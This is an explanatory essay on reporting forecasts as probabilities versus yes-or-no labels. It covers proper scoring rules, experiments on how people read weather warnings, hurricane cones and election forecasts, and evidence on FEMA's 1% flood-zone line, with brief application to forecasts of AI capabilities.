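Averaging isn't always right, however. With an odd number of forecasters and a 50% cutoff, a majority vote gives the same label as the median forecast, which here is 45%. The median is a sensible choice if the 95% might come from a typing error or a misunderstood question, but a poor one if that forecaster has seen test results the others haven't. Someone with the three probabilities can investigate the disagreement and then decide how to combine them, which isn't possible with only the labels "no, no, yes". Surveys that report the share of experts whose forecasts exceed a stated probability lose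 information in the same way.

### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy, the share of labels that turn out right, is the same for a forecaster who says 51% as for one who says 99%. With a 50% cutoff, both are right if the event happens and wrong if it doesn't. Their Brier scores differ, because the Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast x and the outcome: (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't, with lower scores being better. If the event doesn't happen, the 51% forecast scores 0.26 and the 99% forecast scores 0.98. If it does, they score 0.24 and 0.0001.

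The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p and reports x, their expected cost is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports x, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when x = p. A forecaster who believes 60% therefore has an expected score of 0.240 for reporting 60%, 0.248 for 51% and 0.392 for 99%. If every forecast above 50% is labelled "yes", all three reports get the same label, which the forecaster expects to be right 60% of the time.

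Some natural scores lack this property. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a person who gives each colour a one-third chance gets a total error of 4/3. A person who gives each colour no chance gets only 1, whichever ball is drawn, even though the three forecasts can't all be right. This amounts to labelling every ticket in a three-ticket lottery "no". With squared distances, the person who gives each colour a one-third chance has the lower error, 2/3 compared with 1.

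Readers also can't check a forecaster's calibration from labels alone. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 events a 60% chance and 90 events a 10% chance, and 6 of the 10 and 9 of the 90 happen, exactly as forecast. With a 50% cutoff, the record is 6 hits, 4 false alarms, 9 misses and 81 correct negatives. Another forecaster who said 99% for the 10 and 1% for the 90 would have the same record, despite being badly overconfident.

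The forecaster in this example is well calibrated and uses a 50% cutoff, but made nine misses and four false alarms. Taggart and colleagues show that more misses than false alarms are normal for events that happen less than half the time, at least with the bell-shaped forecasts they study. They also warn against inferring a cutoff from error counts. In the example, someone who assumed that the misses and the false alarms did equal total harm would infer a cutoff of 69% instead of 50%.

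Hiding the probability also makes cheating easier. If a "yes" would delay a release, a developer whose forecast is 51% gains a lot by changing it to 49%, and an outsider who sees only the "no" can't detect the change. The Brier score would do little to deter this, because moving an honest forecast by two points worsens the expected score by only 0.0004. Publishing the probability helps mainly because readers would see 49% and 51% as almost the same, so the developer would gain little from the change.

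### Scoring labels fairly

Evaluators can score labels fairly if the forecaster knows the rule beforehand. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster who must give a single answer can choose the best one if they know the scoring function in advance. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), evaluators can either tell the forecaster the scoring function or specify which feature of their probabilities to report. The scoring function and the requested feature have to match.

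Yes-or-no labels can be scored with penalties that match the announced cutoff. If the cutoff is c, each false alarm gets a penalty of c and each miss gets a penalty of 1 − c. Under the cost-loss rule, the best cutoff for these penalties is c/(c + 1 − c) = c, so the honest label also has the lowest expected penalty. Taggart and colleagues build their framework on these penalties.

Many common scores don't state a cutoff but still reward forecasters for using a particular one. The table gives the cutoff with the best expected result under several of the scores that Taggart and colleagues discuss and, for comparison, under plain accuracy.

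| Score | Cutoff it rewards |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% |
| Share of events that got a "yes" | 0%: always warn |
| Share of "yes" labels that were wrong | 100%: never warn |
| Critical success index: hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) |
| Gerrity score, with two categories | How often the event happens |

Under the critical success index, the best cutoff depends on the forecaster's record. It is 36% for the year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 23 misses and 38 false alarms, and it would be lower for a less skilful forecaster. Under the Gerrity score, a forecaster should warn of an event that happens 1% of the time whenever its probability is above 1%, which could produce many false alarms.

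Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, has set yearly targets for its fire weather warnings. In each region, at least 70% of events should get a warning, and no more than 40% of warnings should be false alarms. An idealised, calibrated forecaster can start the year by warning at probabilities above roughly 30%. But if the forecaster nears the end of the year with plenty of hits and too many false alarms, the best way to meet the targets is to warn only when an event is almost certain. The targets therefore give forecasters an incentive to do this, though Taggart and colleagues don't claim that any did.

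Matched penalties remove the reward for choosing a dishonest label. They still treat 51% and 99% alike if the cutoff is 50%, since both forecasts lead to the same action. A result from Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, explains how scores for labels and scores for probabilities are related. As Levinstein presents it, practically every proper scoring rule is a weighted total of the penalties at all possible cutoffs, with the weights reflecting how much the decisions at each cutoff matter. If w(c) is the weight on cutoff c, a forecast of x costs

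∫₀ˣ c w(c) dc if the event does not happen

∫ₓ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc if it does

With w(c) = 2 for every cutoff, these become x² and (1 − x)², the Brier score. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% gets a larger penalty than one of 51% because it would have misled everyone with a cutoff below 99%, rather than only those with a cutoff below 51%.

Weighting all cutoffs equally is itself a choice. Levinstein points out that the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% risk of a house fire matters a lot to someone buying insurance. That difference barely changes the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, puts more weight on cutoffs near 0% and 100% and is better suited to rare disasters.

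Taggart and colleagues also show what a service can do if it keeps the probabilities. They compared two sets of one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years, one automated and one edited by meteorologists. A warning was due if the chance of more than 50 mm or more than 100 mm of rain exceeded 25%. The overall scores were too close to tell which set was better, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the meteorologists'. When the researchers tried other cutoffs on the same forecasts, the meteorologists' warnings scored best at 34%, a 7% improvement, and the automated ones at 16%, a 3% improvement. The meteorologists had been overstating the chance of heavy rain, and the automated system had been understating it. The researchers couldn't have tested other cutoffs if they had only the original labels.

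### Using more than two labels

Weather warnings in New South Wales have tiers of severity, "heavy" and "very heavy" rain. Each tier defines a different event, but the cutoff is a 25% chance for both. If the chance of more than 50 mm is 60% and the chance of more than 100 mm is 20%, the warning is for heavy rain. The tiers give more information about how bad the event could be, but a 26% chance and a 90% chance of heavy rain can still get the same warning.

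Tiers of likelihood apply more than one probability cutoff to the same event. Taggart and colleagues give the example of a "low", "medium" or "high" chance of lightning, with cutoffs at 33% and 67%. If both cutoffs have equal weight, "medium" gets a penalty of 0.33 whether or not there is lightning. "Low" gets a penalty of 1 if there is lightning and 0 if there isn't, while "high" gets 0 if there is lightning and 1 if there isn't. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 60%, the expected penalty is 0.60 for "low", 0.33 for "medium" and 0.40 for "high", so the honest label, "medium", is again the best choice.

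These tiers separate 51% from 99%, and a revision from 49% to 51% no longer changes the label. But 68% and 99% are both labeled "high", and a revision from 66% to 68% moves the forecast up a tier even though a much larger one, from 34% to 66%, doesn't. Adding cutoffs narrows the range of probabilities that share a label.

The table shows how much information remains in a simple case where the forecasts are calibrated and every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. Readers turn each label back into a number, and the last column gives the average Brier score of those numbers.

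| What readers see | What they take it to mean | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The probability | The probability | 0.167 |
| Ten equal tiers | The middle of the tier | 0.168 |
| Three equal tiers | The middle of the tier | 0.176 |
| "Yes" or "no", cut at 50% | 75% or 25% | 0.188 |
| "Yes" or "no", cut at 50% | 100% or 0% | 0.250 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from readers treating "yes" as certain and "no" as impossible. These readers score no better than someone who answers 50% every time. Replacing the two labels with three tiers that have published boundaries recovers most of the lost accuracy, and using ten tiers recovers almost all of it.

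Real forecasts of dangerous events tend to bunch near zero, where equal tiers work much less well. A 0.1% chance and a 30% chance of a disaster are both "low", although a developer with a 1% cutoff should ignore the first and act on the second. An agency can put a boundary at 1%, but then it has to know which cutoffs its readers use. Readers can't calculate accurate totals from tiers either. The ten capabilities with a 30% chance each would all be labeled "low", and a reader who knows that "low" means 33% or less could conclude only that the expected number of arrivals is between 0 and 3.3.

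## Experiments on how people read labels and probabilities

Readers of a label lose the most accuracy if they take "yes" to mean certain and "no" to mean impossible. Psychologists can test whether people do this by showing randomly assigned groups the same forecast in different forms, then comparing what each group believes and does. Most of these experiments use weather forecasts, and in one long series, students decide whether to salt a road.

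### Salting a road

In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) devised a game in which each player looks after a town's roads in winter. Every day the player sees a forecast of the overnight low and either pays for salt or risks a larger penalty if it freezes. Players who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than players who saw only the temperature forecast.

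Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used the game to compare probabilities with yes-or-no advice. In their first experiment, 304 students each played 120 days. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty was $6,000, so the best cutoff was one-sixth, or about 17%. One group saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. A second group also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 "days like this". The fourth saw the temperature and a computer's advice, which was to salt whenever the probability was 17% or more. This advice was a label with the best possible cutoff, but the players didn't know the cutoff.

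The table covers the 150 players who started with the more accurate forecasts. "Extra cost" is the expected cost of a player's choices minus the expected cost of the best choices, so a lucky run of warm nights doesn't affect it.

| What players saw | Extra cost per day | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and probability | $223 | 2.58 |
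| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

Compared with the temperature alone, the probability saved players $108 a day, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The advice saved them $38, which could easily be chance. Players who always followed the advice would have had no extra cost, but on average they stopped following it after three days, perhaps because of its false alarms. In the more accurate half of the game, 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt came before nights that stayed above freezing.

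In the other half of the game, the typical forecast error was twice as large, 6.5°F instead of 3.3°F, and every group made worse decisions. On days when salting was the right choice in both halves, players who saw a probability or frequency salted more often after the forecasts got worse (72% of the time, up from 64%), while the other players salted less often (58%, down from 63%). Showing players a probability or frequency raised their trust in the forecasts, but trust fell by a similar amount in all four groups when the errors grew.

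Trust also depended on which forecasts players saw first. Players who began with the poor forecasts gave the better ones an average trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from players who saw the better ones first. Among the 134 players who began with the poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference to decisions. The savings in the table may therefore depend on people having a good first experience with a forecaster.

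When the chance of freezing was 17% to 23%, just above the best cutoff, players who saw the probability wrongly left the road unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for players who saw only the temperature. A 20% chance may have looked too small to act on. Of the 155 players who saw a probability or frequency, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty when they described their strategy. The few in the probability group who reported using a probability cutoff put it at about 31% on average.

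The payments may have encouraged some of this risk-taking. Players earned $1 for every $1,000 they had left beyond what they would have had by salting every night, so a player who salted every night earned nothing. Yet in every group, the average player's choices had a higher expected cost than salting every night.

In a second experiment, with 169 students, Joslyn and LeClerc explained the advice. One group saw the full calculation, including the 17% cutoff, and another read that the advice would pay off in the long run despite its false alarms. Neither explanation significantly reduced costs or raised trust. Near the cutoff, the error rate was 41% for players who saw only the temperature, 35% for those given the advice without an explanation, and 34% for those given the calculation. Publishing the cutoff behind a label may therefore not be enough to get people to follow it.

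In a third experiment, with 178 students, combining advice with a probability or frequency lowered the expected cost. It was $1,034 a day with advice and a probability, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. No group got a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the advice added.

### Changing the cutoff

A warning service can raise its cutoff to reduce false alarms and avoid losing people's trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this in a 60-day version of the game, with 354 students in the final analysis. The penalty was now $5,000, which made 20% the best cutoff. The computer's cutoff for recommending salt was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the players with advice also saw the probability.

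| Cutoff for advice | "Salt" advice that was a false alarm | Misses (of 18 freezing nights) | Expected daily cost of always obeying | Actual choices, advice only | Actual choices, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

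Raising the cutoff from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or how closely players followed the advice. Adding the probability to advice based on the 20% cutoff saved $59 a day, or about 0.9 standard deviations, and players followed the advice more closely. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, but the increase could be due to chance.

Too many false alarms did some harm. Players given advice with a 10% cutoff and no probability did no better than a group that saw only the temperature, and both groups' choices cost $1,084. Players given advice with a 40% cutoff did better than if they had always followed it, because they sometimes salted when the advice was not to.

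The experiment gives only a limited picture of the cry-wolf effect because more than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms in every group. The results don't show how people would respond to a service whose warnings are usually right.

### Ranges and cones that look like facts

People do not always take a bare forecast literally. In the first road experiment, the most common temperature cutoff among players who described one was 34°F, two degrees above freezing, which suggests that they allowed for error. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) asked people for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Those who had seen only a single forecast expected more uncertainty than the forecasters did, and they named a wider range than people who had also seen the range that should contain the temperature 80% of the time.

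Showing uncertainty can also mislead readers, though. In the same research, some people viewed a forecast with its 80% range drawn as a bracket around it. A key explained each number, but 36% of the participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from the same laboratory, calls this mistake of reading uncertainty as a definite forecast a deterministic construal error.

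The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic, but the error was about as common each time. It almost disappeared when they replaced the graphic with text, which 94% of people read correctly. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) also found that leaving out the graphic eliminated this kind of error. Despite these misreadings, the bracket helped people decide when to issue a freeze warning, and their decisions were about as good overall as those of people who read the text.

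Hurricane maps lead to a similar mistake. The National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's predicted path so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts become less certain further ahead. It does not show the size of the storm, and its edge depends on the probability chosen, much like the edge of a wet area on a flood map.

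Ruginski and colleagues (2016) showed each participant a hurricane forecast in one of five displays (three versions of the cone, a single predicted path, or a set of possible paths) and asked them to estimate the damage at a given place. Participants who saw a cone expected more damage at places the storm would reach later, while those who saw the set of paths expected less damage there. Those who saw a cone were also significantly more likely to report that the display showed the hurricane growing.

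The storm's centre leaves the cone about one time in three, and its winds reach well beyond the centre, so a house just outside the cone can still be hit. A person who takes the edge of the cone for the edge of the storm could easily conclude that the house is safe. Ruginski and colleagues asked about damage, not whether people would leave home, so their results are more direct evidence of the misreading than of a false sense of safety.

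Showing a storm's possible paths separately can also mislead people. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) asked 182 students to estimate a storm's size or wind speed when it reached an oil rig. People who saw a cone tended to read it as information about size, while people who saw separate paths tended to think the storm was weaker away from the centre. In further experiments, people gave too much weight to a single path that happened to cross the rig. The paths are only a sample of what could happen, so a place between two of them can be in as much danger as a place under one.

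### Maps with one line or several shades

Conventional tornado warnings closely resemble wet-or-dry flood maps, because each warning is a polygon and people are either inside or outside it. Ash and colleagues (2014) compared this polygon with coloured maps showing the probability of a tornado at each place. People with the coloured maps better understood how the danger varied. People with the polygon tended to assume that the danger was about the same everywhere inside it, although the danger is usually lower near the south-western edge and higher towards the north-east.

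The same thing can happen with ranges of numbers. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave people ranges for the yearly rainfall of fictitious towns. Values near the middle of each range were the most likely, but people tended to treat every value in the range as about equally likely. If readers of a wet-or-dry map do the same, they will treat a cell with a 51% chance of flooding much like one with a 99% chance.

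A better understanding of the danger doesn't always change what people decide to do. Miran and colleagues (2019) found that, compared with the polygon, coloured probability maps raised concern, fear and willingness to take protective action where the chance of a tornado was above 60%. Between 0 and 40%, the two formats produced similar responses. Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern, with a benefit above 50% and little difference below. If a disaster calls for action at a 5% chance, these results give little reason to expect that a probability map would lead more people to protect themselves.

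The best format can also depend on how much time people have. Cheong and colleagues (2016) tested maps and text that gave the chance of a wildfire reaching an area. People made similar evacuation decisions across formats when they had time to think, but under time pressure those with coloured maps did better. An official who has minutes to act may therefore need a different display from someone reading a forecast about 2030.

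### A chance of winning is not a share of the vote

Election forecasts show that a correct probability can still mislead people. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a margin of error of four percentage points. If errors follow a bell curve and the margin covers 95% of them, the standard error is about two points. The candidate needs more than 50% to win, which is one standard error below the forecast, so the chance of winning is about 84%. Raising the expected share to 54% would raise that chance to about 98%.

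In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) tested how people respond to two correct ways of presenting the same election forecast. In an experiment within a national survey, some people saw a candidate's chance of winning a hypothetical race, and others saw the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. People who saw the chance of winning were substantially more certain about who would win, and Westwood and colleagues report that these forecasts confused many of them. Anyone who mistakes an 84% chance of winning for a share of the vote would expect a landslide. The Pew Research Center adds that such forecasts can make people think the winner will win more decisively.

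The forecasts also reduced turnout in the researchers' experiments, which suggests that a probability can affect an event as well as people's beliefs about it. However, much less is at stake for a person who abstains in an experiment than for one who misses a real election.

The experiment shows that a probability needs a clear statement of what it is a probability of. Forecasts about AI can cause the same confusion. Readers could take "an 80% chance that the system will complete this job" to mean "the system will complete 80% of the job", even though a system that does 80% of every job may never finish one. The experiment doesn't show that labels are better than numbers, because both groups saw numbers. Neither group saw a plain statement that the candidate "will win", which might have made people even more certain.

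### What people understand by "likely"

Some forecasters write "likely" or "possible" instead of giving a number. These words show that the outcome is uncertain, but different readers take the same word to mean very different probabilities. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* covers one experiment in which people assigned "likely" probabilities from 50% to 99%, and another in which answers for "possible" clustered around 5% and 55%. An official who writes that a disaster is "possible" may therefore alarm some readers and reassure others.

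The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tries to solve this with a fixed scale. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. This makes the word a label with a published cutoff, but readers have to know the scale or look it up.

Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) found that people understood climate risks better when the numerical range was printed beside the word than when they saw the word alone. In the road experiment, explaining the cutoff made no difference. But that experiment, by Joslyn and LeClerc, measured whether players followed advice, while Budescu and colleagues measured understanding, and a person can understand exactly what a label means and still prefer a different cutoff.

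As with any tier, readers still can't tell where in the range the forecast lies. If the forecaster has a single probability, printing it beside the word would solve this.

### Applying the results to AI forecasts

None of these experiments used forecasts about AI. No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have compared how people read the same AI forecast when it is shown as a probability and when it is shown as a label with a known cutoff.

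The weather experiments give good evidence that the format of a forecast can change decisions. Experimenters assign formats at random, so differences in education or caution are unlikely to explain a difference between large groups. The benefits of numbers also don't seem to depend on a university education. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* reports that people who had not gone beyond high school benefited in the same way as people who had been to college.

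The road game is most like using an AI system for many similar jobs. The user learns after each attempt whether the system succeeded, and may know how bad a failure would be. A stated success rate could help them decide when to check the system's work, just as the chance of freezing helped players decide when to salt the road.

A forecast that a dangerous capability will arrive by 2030 is very different from the forecasts in the road game. It concerns a single event, the outcome may not be known for years, and nobody can state the penalty as a simple sum of money. The road game's probabilities were also calibrated by design, while a forecaster of new AI capabilities may have no comparable record. People have seen many wrong weather forecasts, which probably helps them doubt a temperature given without a probability, but they may not know how much to doubt the statement "AI systems will not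 be able to do this".

The stakes also differ. A good player in the first road experiment could expect to win $5 to $10, far less than the cost of leaving home before a hurricane or delaying a product. Field studies are better evidence of what people do in those situations, but it is harder to tell from them whether the format of the forecast caused the behaviour.

Researchers could test how a cutoff affects readers of an AI forecast. One group would read that a capability has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, another would read that it "will not" arrive by then, and a third would read both statements and the 50% cutoff. Each person would then choose, at several prices, between paying for protection and accepting a possible loss. If people follow the cost-loss rule, someone who reads only "will not" but would pay up to a tenth of the loss is acting as if the chance were about 10%. Comparing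 the average highest price people would pay in each group would show how much the label changes the probability they act on.

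## Field evidence from flood zones and storm warnings

People who live near the edge of an American flood zone have far more at stake than players in a road-salting game. Which side of the line a house is on affects whether its owner must buy insurance, how high a builder must raise the floor and what a buyer will pay. But houses are not randomly assigned to each side, so it is hard to separate the effect of the label from the effect of living closer to a river.

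### The 1% line

FEMA's 1% flood zone, officially the Special Flood Hazard Area, affects what owners and builders must do. In communities that belong to the national flood insurance programme, owners in the zone must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage, according to *What are Flood Zones and Maps?* on FloodSmart, the programme's consumer website. New houses there must have their lowest floor at or above the base flood elevation, the height that water has a 1% chance of reaching in a year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) reports that access to federal buyouts of flood-prone homes also depends on the zone.

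The 1% cutoff is a compromise between safety and development. The National Academies' *Failing to Communicate Flood Risk & The 100-Year Floodplain*, a set of slides, lists three purposes for the zone: setting insurance rates, creating standards for new buildings and discouraging building on the flood plain. According to the slides, people now also use the zone to tell families how likely their houses are to flood, which is not one of those purposes.

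The cost-loss rule would give a different cutoff for each duty, so a single 1% line can't be the best cutoff for all of them. For example, raising the floor of a planned house costs much less than raising an existing one, so it is worth doing at a lower probability of flooding.

The 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage applies only to a house exactly on the flood zone's boundary. Houses further inside can have a much higher chance, as the table shows, again assuming that floods in different years are independent.

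| Chance of flooding in a year | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | In the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6% | No |
| 0.9% | 24% | No |
| 1% | 26% | Yes |
| 4% | 71% | Yes |

When the annual chance of a flood rises from 0.9% to 1%, all the duties attached to the flood-zone label take effect, though the danger has barely changed. A further rise to 4% nearly triples the chance of a flood over 30 years but doesn't change the label.

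### Insurance and claims on each side

In *The National Flood Insurance Program's Market Penetration Rate*, Dixon and colleagues (2006) at the RAND Corporation estimated that about half of single-family homes inside the flood zone had flood insurance, compared with about 1% of those outside. The legal duty to buy insurance and the greater danger inside the zone each explain some of this gap. Owners without a mortgage have no such duty, which helps explain why so many homes inside the zone had no insurance.

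Only about 4% of homeowners nationwide have flood insurance, according to North Carolina State University research reported in Insurance Journal. The researchers blame FEMA's maps for much of this. The maps probably discourage some people from buying insurance, but we can't tell from the 4% figure how many, because owners may also skip it to save money or because they expect government aid after a disaster.

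Many flood claims come from outside the flood zone line. FloodSmart puts the share at one in three. FEMA's Technical Mapping Advisory Council (TMAC, 2021) puts it at about 40% for claims filed between 2015 and 2019.

Even a perfectly drawn line could produce these shares, so they don't prove that the line is in the wrong place. Suppose that 1,000 homes inside the zone have an average 2% chance of flooding each year, and 20,000 homes outside have an average 0.05% chance. In an average year, 20 homes flood inside and 10 outside. A third of the flooded homes are outside the zone, even though a home inside is 40 times as likely to flood. Claims also come only from insured homes, so the share of flooded homes outside the zone is probably higher than the share of claims.

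### Is the cutoff or the map at fault?

Suppose two houses outside the zone flood in the same storm. One had a 0.8% chance each year, as FEMA's engineers correctly estimated. The other had a 3% chance, but the engineers used old data and estimated 0.5%. The cutoff hid a real danger from the first owner that a map of probabilities would have shown. The same map would have given the second owner the wrong number, and only better modelling would have helped.

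Much of the criticism of FEMA's zones concerns the second kind of house. In *Predicting flood damage probability across the conterminous United States*, Collins, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to estimate where floods were likely to cause damage. They found a high probability of damage on more than a million square miles, about a third of the contiguous United States. This was over 790,000 square miles more than FEMA's zones cover, according to *U.S. Flood Damage Risk Is Underestimated*, an article from the Association of State Floodplain Managers.

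The comparison overstates the errors in FEMA's maps if readers assume all 790,000 square miles belong in the 1% zone. Collins and colleagues predicted damage rather than the presence of water, and their "high probability" category has its own cutoff. Their result also covers 14 years, over which a 1% annual chance grows to 13%. Some of the extra land could therefore be outside a perfectly accurate 1% line.

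Collins and colleagues nonetheless give good reasons to think many of the maps are wrong. They attribute the mismatch between zones and damage to incomplete mapping and to changes in land use and climate. The probability of damage tended to be highest in low-lying places near streams, with extreme rainfall and many urban roads. According to the university's summary, FEMA's maps also don't account for intense rain or rising seas. Lowering the cutoff from 1% to 0.2% on a map of river flooding would widen the zone along the river, but it wouldn't add a street several miles away that floods when the storm drains overflow.

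TMAC argues that the cutoff itself leads people on both sides of it to think of land as either dangerous or safe, so a flood beyond the zone surprises them and they lose confidence in the government. It also worries that local officials treat the federal minimum as good enough when they decide where people may build. These claims are plausible and fit the experiments on tornado maps, but they are the judgement of experienced advisers, not measurements. The National Academies' *Mapping and Risk Communication*, a chapter from an earlier review of FEMA's maps, noted that US researchers had done little formal work on how best to use maps to explain flood risk.

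### Building next to the line

If people treat land just outside the flood zone as safe, developers have a reason to build right up to the boundary. The U.S. Geological Survey points out that building there is also cheaper because the insurance requirement and structural rules don't apply.

Sanchez and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 2,300 counties, using development from 2001 to 2019 and projections to 2060. They found that 24% of development was within 250 metres of the flood zone. Claims Journal's *FEMA Maps Lead to Development in Flood-Risk Areas, University Study Shows* (2025) also reports their figures for Beaufort County, North Carolina, after Hurricane Florence. Most flooded buildings there were inside the zone, but 23%, almost 2,000 buildings, were just outside it.

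The Beaufort figures show that land just outside the zone can be dangerous, but the 24% doesn't show that the line caused people to build there. Georgina Sanchez, the lead author, told Claims Journal that developers look for land flat enough to build on, which is often along streams. They might have chosen the same land even if FEMA had never drawn a line. Whether 24% is a lot also depends on how much of the country's buildable land is within the same 250 metres. A more convincing test would track building in places where a new map moved the line and compare it with building on similar land whose label stayed the same.

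Other evidence suggests that the zone has discouraged some building inside it. *Floodplain Development Largely Concentrated in Gulf Coast States* (Ionescu, 2024) describes research that found fewer structures were being built in flood plains than is commonly believed. A separate paper found that routine municipal practices were among the most effective ways to limit such building. Earlier studies had covered only small areas, so *A nationwide analysis of community-level floodplain development outcomes and key influences* (Agopian, 2024) introduced two national indexes of flood-plain building.

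The same policy could reduce building inside the line and produce a cluster of houses just outside it. Counting houses near the line doesn't show whether the policy made them safer, because that depends on where they would otherwise have been built. If a rule moves a planned house from land with a 2% annual chance of flooding to land with a 0.6% chance, the danger to that house falls by more than two-thirds. But if the low cost of land just outside the zone attracts a house that would otherwise have gone up on a hill, the danger rises.

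Levees create a similar problem. In *Unnatural Disaster*, a 2008 article about floods on the Mississippi, Larry Buss of the US Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the insurance programme's requirements, flood-plain rules no longer apply to the land behind it, and new building can follow. A levee that reduces the annual chance of flooding from 5% to 0.9% makes each existing house much safer, but it also puts the land just below the cutoff. If the number of houses behind the levee then grows tenfold, the expected number of flooded houses rises by 80%.

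### When money depends on the line

People have a reason to dispute a label that costs them money. In *The effect of information about climate risk on property values*, Hino and Burke (2021) followed house sales as FEMA updated its maps and found that a home's price fell by about 2% when a new map put it in the flood plain. They argue that this drop is too small to reflect the full cost of the risk. The drop was larger in states where sellers must tell buyers about flood risk, which suggests that many buyers elsewhere don't notice the label.

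Owners can ask FEMA to take their property out of a flood zone, but Insurance Journal found no comparable way for them to ask to be put in one. This could bias the maps toward leaving homes out. Suppose a map wrongly includes 100 homes and wrongly leaves out another 100. If 60 owners in the first group appeal successfully and nobody corrects the other errors, the map will wrongly include 40 homes and still leave out 100. It will then undercount the homes in danger by 60, even though every appeal was justified.

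After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York City in 2012, FEMA proposed new flood zones that were much larger than the old ones. The city appealed in 2015, arguing that errors in FEMA's modelling of storms and tides had raised the expected water level by more than two feet in many areas. By the city's count, the errors had put about 26,000 buildings and 170,000 residents in the zone unnecessarily. FEMA agreed in 2016 to redraw the maps.

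The city had a strong financial interest in smaller zones because of insurance costs, but it also had a technical case that persuaded FEMA. While FEMA worked on new maps, the 2007 maps still determined who had to buy insurance. The city's building code used whichever set was stricter, so a house outside the insurance zone could still have to meet the flood-zone construction rules.

Disputes can also prevent officials from changing an event definition. FEMA applies its strictest coastal building standards where it expects breaking waves of at least three feet, a threshold the Army Corps of Engineers recommended in 1975. After Hurricane Opal in 1995, researchers found that some buildings outside this area had suffered the kind of damage expected inside it, and later tests suggested that waves of one to two feet could damage buildings. In 2007 FEMA began drawing a second line, for 1.5-foot waves,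 on maps of three Mississippi counties. The new line served only as guidance for reconstruction and did not change insurance or building rules, which would have been much harder for FEMA to do.

Lawmakers can also decide not to draw a line. The insurance programme has the authority to map coastal zones at risk of erosion, but Congress declined to approve the mapping in 1994 and told FEMA to study the problem instead.

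### Graded prices and yes-or-no duties

TMAC advises FEMA to show flood danger as a range from low to high. Its proposal starts with a map that shows the annual chance of flooding for each small square of land. Analysts then combine that chance with the likely damage to each building to get an average yearly loss. If two houses each have a 1% annual chance of flooding, and a flood would cost one owner $20,000 and the other $200,000, their average losses are $200 and $2,000 a year. The second owner has much more reason to spend money on protection, even though both houses have the same label.

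The council also wants maps to show how uncertain the line is. FEMA draws the line at its best estimate of how far a 1% flood would reach, so a site just outside it could still have a 50% chance of flooding in such an event. A more cautious buyer could use the probabilities to find land that they were 95% confident would stay dry in that flood. This adds a second cutoff, for confidence in the estimate, to the 1% cutoff for the flood.

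Some European countries already used graded flood maps when the National Academies reviewed FEMA's work. A Czech system divided flood plains into as many as six zones, and maps of the Mosel in Germany used three colours to show danger, based on the depth and speed of the water. The review also described a hypothetical American website that would give the probability, the event definition and the time window together. Someone could type in an address and learn that the building had a 26% chance of flooding to a depth of 2.3 feet or more in the next 30 years.

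FEMA has gone furthest with graded information in its insurance prices. Under Risk Rating 2.0, which began in 2021, a premium reflects the individual building's risk, based on factors such as its distance from water, its elevation and the cost of rebuilding it. According to FloodSmart, the flood zone and the building's height relative to the base flood elevation are no longer the only factors in the price. A premium that rises with the probability of flooding doesn't need a cutoff, because owners with a 0.9% and a 1% chance can pay almost the same.

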